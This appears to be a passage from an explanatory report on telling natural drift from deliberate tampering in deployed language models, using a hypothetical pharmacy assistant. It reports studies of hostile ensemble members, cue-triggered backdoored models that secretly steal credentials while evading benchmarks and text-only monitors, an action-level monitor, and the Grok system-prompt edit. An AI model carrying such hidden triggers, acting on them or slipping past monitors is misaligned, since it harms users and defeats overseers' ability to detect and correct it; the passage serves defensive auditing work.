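| Share of the sample from after the turn | Drift score |
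|---|---|
| None (two clean samples) | 0.033 |
| 10% | 0.036 |
| 20% | 0.074 |
| 30% | 0.105 |
| 100% | 0.358 |

The harm can be large even when the score at 10% is close to noise, because most of the sample dates from before the turn, while the hostile models may already be arguing for wrong answers to every new question. When the whole labelled sample predated the turn, a method that weighted each model by its past record answered only 17% of new questions correctly, compared with 37% for a simple majority vote.

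The score measures behaviour rather than intent. It reached 0.202 on medical questions and 0.193 on MMLU when the models were hostile in both samples and differed only in how they chose their wrong answers. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* also treats a stale model, a poisoned fine-tune and a manipulated prompt as the same threat. This is reasonable for a group that only needs to know which member to distrust, but it means a high score can't distinguish neglect from an attack. The method also requires correct answers for the sample. The researchers made the models hostile with instructions, not fine-tuning.

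### Behaviour that averages hide

Standard safety benchmarks did not separate the poisoned models from the controls in *SilentCall*. These are the percentage scores for the 8B model:

| Benchmark | Original | Benign control | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 67.0 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| BBQ (social bias in answers) | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| XSTest (unnecessary refusals) | 78.3 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
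| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 42.2 | 35.4 | 33.0 |

On TruthfulQA, harmless fine-tuning lowered the control model's score by 11.7 points, and the poisoned model scored almost the same. An operator who compared either model with the original would see a large drop and might suspect an attack. On XSTest, the poisoned model scored slightly better. The 7.7-point gap on BBQ looks more promising, but it was only 1.6 points for the 4B model, and a single control run can't show whether the larger gap is noise.

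Pallakonda and colleagues explain that benchmarks measure average behaviour, while the poisoned models act like the controls unless the cue is present. Training loss was no better a warning. Four runs with the same settings ended with losses within 0.007 of each other, but the rate of hidden behaviour on requests with the cue ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

The same dilution affects live traffic. Suppose one in every 10,000 requests to the pharmacy carries a cue, and the model misbehaves on 99% of those requests. The failure rate then rises by

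0.99 × 1/10,000 = 0.000099

or 0.0099 percentage points, from 1% to about 1.01%. The sample-size formula from the discussion of thresholds gives, for 80% power,

n = 2.8² × (0.0099 + 0.0100) / 0.000099² ≈ 16 million

The pharmacy would have to grade 16 million answers from each version to detect the change reliably. Only about 1,600 answers in each sample would come from requests with the cue.

Grouping the answers can make the problem much easier. If the cue is a region or a type of account, the pharmacy can calculate a separate failure rate for each one. With a normal rate of 1%, the chance that at least five of ten answers in a group fail is about one in 40 million, so the pharmacy could check a million groups of ten with only about a 2% chance of a false alarm. Ten requests with the cue would arrive among roughly 100,000 requests, far fewer than 16 million. But this calculation assumes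 that failures are independent, which they wouldn't be if the judge always misgraded one topic. The pharmacy also has to record the feature that acts as the cue and think of grouping by it.

Even the right grouping fails if the judge sees only the text. At the standard setting in *SilentCall*, none of the agents' replies mentioned the stolen credentials, so the replies looked normal even on requests with the cue. To detect the theft, the monitor needs a log of the agent's actions.

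Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examines each action before it runs. A small classifier screens the actions, and a language model then reads the conversation behind the most suspicious ones to decide whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor stopped all 3,181 harmful actions in the test and flagged 1.73% of 6,826 legitimate ones. All the harmful actions were copies of one command, so the test shows that the monitor recognises that command in different conversations but doesn't show whether it would recognise other attacks. The monitor needs no baseline and doesn't measure drift, and it would raise the same alarm if a model had learned the action by accident.

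The researchers also looked for signs of the hidden behaviour without using the cue. At a temperature of 2.0, far above normal settings, the poisoned models attempted the harmful action on about 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts. The controls never did so in 12,000 attempts at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. This difference is much clearer than the one on the benchmarks, but the researchers found the action by searching for a command they already knew. They have not tested whether the method works when an auditor doesn't know what to look for.

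### Abrupt and gradual change

A simple rule is to treat abrupt change as a sign of an attack and gradual change as natural drift. Zhang, Wang and colleagues similarly regard sudden or unusually large weight changes in model updates as a possible sign of tampering. The rule makes some sense when a model's weights stay fixed and its users' habits change slowly, because a sudden change would then be unexpected.

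Abrupt change is normal after fine-tuning, whether the training data were good or bad. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, 100 ordinary examples were enough to weaken refusals sharply. Bao and colleagues found that the size of the weight change is also a poor guide. Gradual change doesn't rule out manipulation either, since the sabotage in Helm and colleagues' simulation could be slow enough to go undetected against a moving baseline.

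Abruptness adds little evidence that a change is an attack. Suppose that 1% of the unexpected changes the pharmacy investigates are attacks, and that 90% of attacks and 80% of other changes are abrupt. By Bayes' rule, learning that a change was abrupt raises the probability of an attack from 1% to about 1.1%.

Comparing the timing of drift with a log of planned changes can help tell manipulation from harmless change. If 80% of attacks but only 5% of other changes have no matching log entry, a missing entry raises the probability of an attack from 1% to about 14%. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. A missing entry is a reason to investigate but does not establish manipulation, because a serving fault or a careless employee can also cause an unlogged change. An attack that arrives with a planned release would have a log entry like any other update.

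### The Grok prompt changes

Change records were decisive when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, malfunctioned on May 14, 2025. For several hours, it spread false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, users noticed because the claims appeared in answers to unrelated questions.

Two days later xAI announced that someone had altered the system prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X without authorisation. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", the company said in a statement quoted by IT-Online. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit had got around the company's review process. In February, xAI had blamed another unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored some sources.

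A drift monitor on the bot would have detected a sudden change across many topics, but it couldn't have shown whether an employee had broken the rules or the company had approved a bad prompt. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which X users received a Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI's side blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. All three involved the system prompt, so even knowing how the behaviour was changed would not have revealed the intent behind it.

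The case also shows why the choice of monitor matters. An audit of the weights would have found nothing, because the edit changed only the prompt. Tests through the API would probably have missed it too, since the edit affected the bot on X.

xAI could state when the edit happened and what it told the model to do, presumably because it had a record of the change. But the explanation still comes from the company, which had an interest in blaming an individual. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public can review each change. It also promised stricter checks on edits and a team that would look around the clock for bad answers its automated systems had missed.

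Publishing the prompts lets outsiders compare versions, but not confirm that the bot uses the published text. The published prompts also don't explain every suspicious answer. When Grok later questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the May 14 edit was responsible.

### What each sign can establish

Drift alone is weak evidence of intent, so an investigator has to look at its details. One of these is breadth, meaning how many topics and users the change affects. Breadth doesn't reliably distinguish attacks from accidents, because either can be narrow or broad. The Grok edit and the hidden behaviour in *SilentCall* were both deliberate, but the first affected unrelated questions and the second appeared only with its cue. Among accidents, harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals on many topics, while Anthropic's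 routing fault at first affected only a small share of requests to one model.

Drift that depends on a cue is more suspicious, especially if the behaviour is harmful and serves no declared purpose. If the pharmacy's assistant helped forgers only when their message contained an odd phrase, an ordinary fine-tune on delivery questions would be unlikely to explain it. But models also learn conditions that nobody planted. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the harmful drift appeared only with reasoning switched off, although his training data contained no such cue. Some harmless products also depend on cues, such as a model that answers doctors in a different style.

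The pharmacy can test whether particular data caused the change by retraining from the same original model without them. If a model trained without the contractor's examples refuses forgery requests again, those examples are the likely cause. As with any matched benign control, the pharmacy should replace them with harmless examples and repeat the training with several random seeds. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the contractor acted on purpose or copied the examples from a bad source by mistake. To find that out, the pharmacy would have to check where the examples came from and who approved them, which an auditing agent with access to the job could begin to do.

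| Sign | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Which release or edit came just before the change, and whether the log has a gap | Intent, because planned updates are often abrupt and attacks can be slow |
| Breadth | Which topics, users and products need attention | Whether the cause was an attack, because attacks and accidents can both be narrow or broad |
| Dependence on a cue | That the behaviour follows a condition, which is suspicious if it is harmful and undeclared | Who caused it, or that no other cue exists |
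| Comparison with a clean retrain | Whether particular training data caused the change | Whether someone chose those data on purpose, or whether a prompt or serving fault is to blame |
| Data and change records | Who changed what, when, and with whose approval | Changes that the records omit or misstate, or how much the outputs drifted |
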